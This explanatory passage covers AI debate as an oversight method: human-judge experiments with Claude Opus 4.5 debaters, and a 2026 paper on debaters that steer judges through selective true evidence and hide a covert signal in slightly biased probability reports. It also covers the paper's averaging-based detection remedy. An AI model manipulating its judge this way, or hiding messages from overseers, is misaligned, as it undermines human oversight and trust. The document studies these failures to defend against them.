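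These liars had no opponent, so this isn't evidence against debate. It does show that the true side's advantage has to come from the refuter, because listeners can't reliably tell a true argument from a false one. It also shows how much people depend on finding out afterwards who was right, which a judge can't do when the questions have no known answers.

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that a refuter helps human judges modestly. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific developments. The share of people who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing from a single adviser brought no improvement. The debates clearly moved people towards the truth. But the percentages imply only 92 judges, so the final figure is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, which is too much to establish that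 the true side won more often than chance.

When groups of similar judges discussed a debate, outnumbered judges with the correct view gave it up more often than outnumbered judges with the wrong view adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. Because these judges weren't lying, the result concerns how persuasive false positions are rather than deliberate deception, but a liar could benefit from the same weakness.

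### Choosing among true statements

Even if all four links hold and the judge always reaches the right verdict, a debater can still influence what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove it in several ways. If the debater also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, it can select the evidence that suggests that cause. It wins with true statements, and its opponent gains nothing by objecting to the selection because the bridge is unsafe either way.

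Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this problem. One debater reports a probability for each step of a long calculation, and the opponent can challenge any report that seems too far off. Small errors are allowed because both sides must estimate the probabilities from samples. The debater can use this allowance to signal the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, by making every report slightly too high for yes or slightly too low for no.

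If the shift is small enough, it changes the debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the signals add up. Until the answer is fully revealed, the amount of information that gets through grows at least in proportion to

(size of the shift)² × number of steps.

A shift half as large therefore needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

The proposed remedy lets the opponent also challenge a consistent shift across many recent reports. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a steady shift does not, so averaging over 100 reports instead of one can detect a shift about ten times smaller. With this rule, a debater whose shift is large enough to detect wins at most one debate in 150, while one who reports honestly on a true claim wins at least three in five. However, the judge has more to check, and shifts too small to detect remain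 possible.

The theorems concern hidden information in a simplified game. They don't show that trained debaters would behave this way, or that a judge would notice the signal and act on it. But they identify a kind of influence that generator-verifier gaps can't measure, because a verifier receives a full score for accepting a correct answer, whatever else the argument led it to believe.
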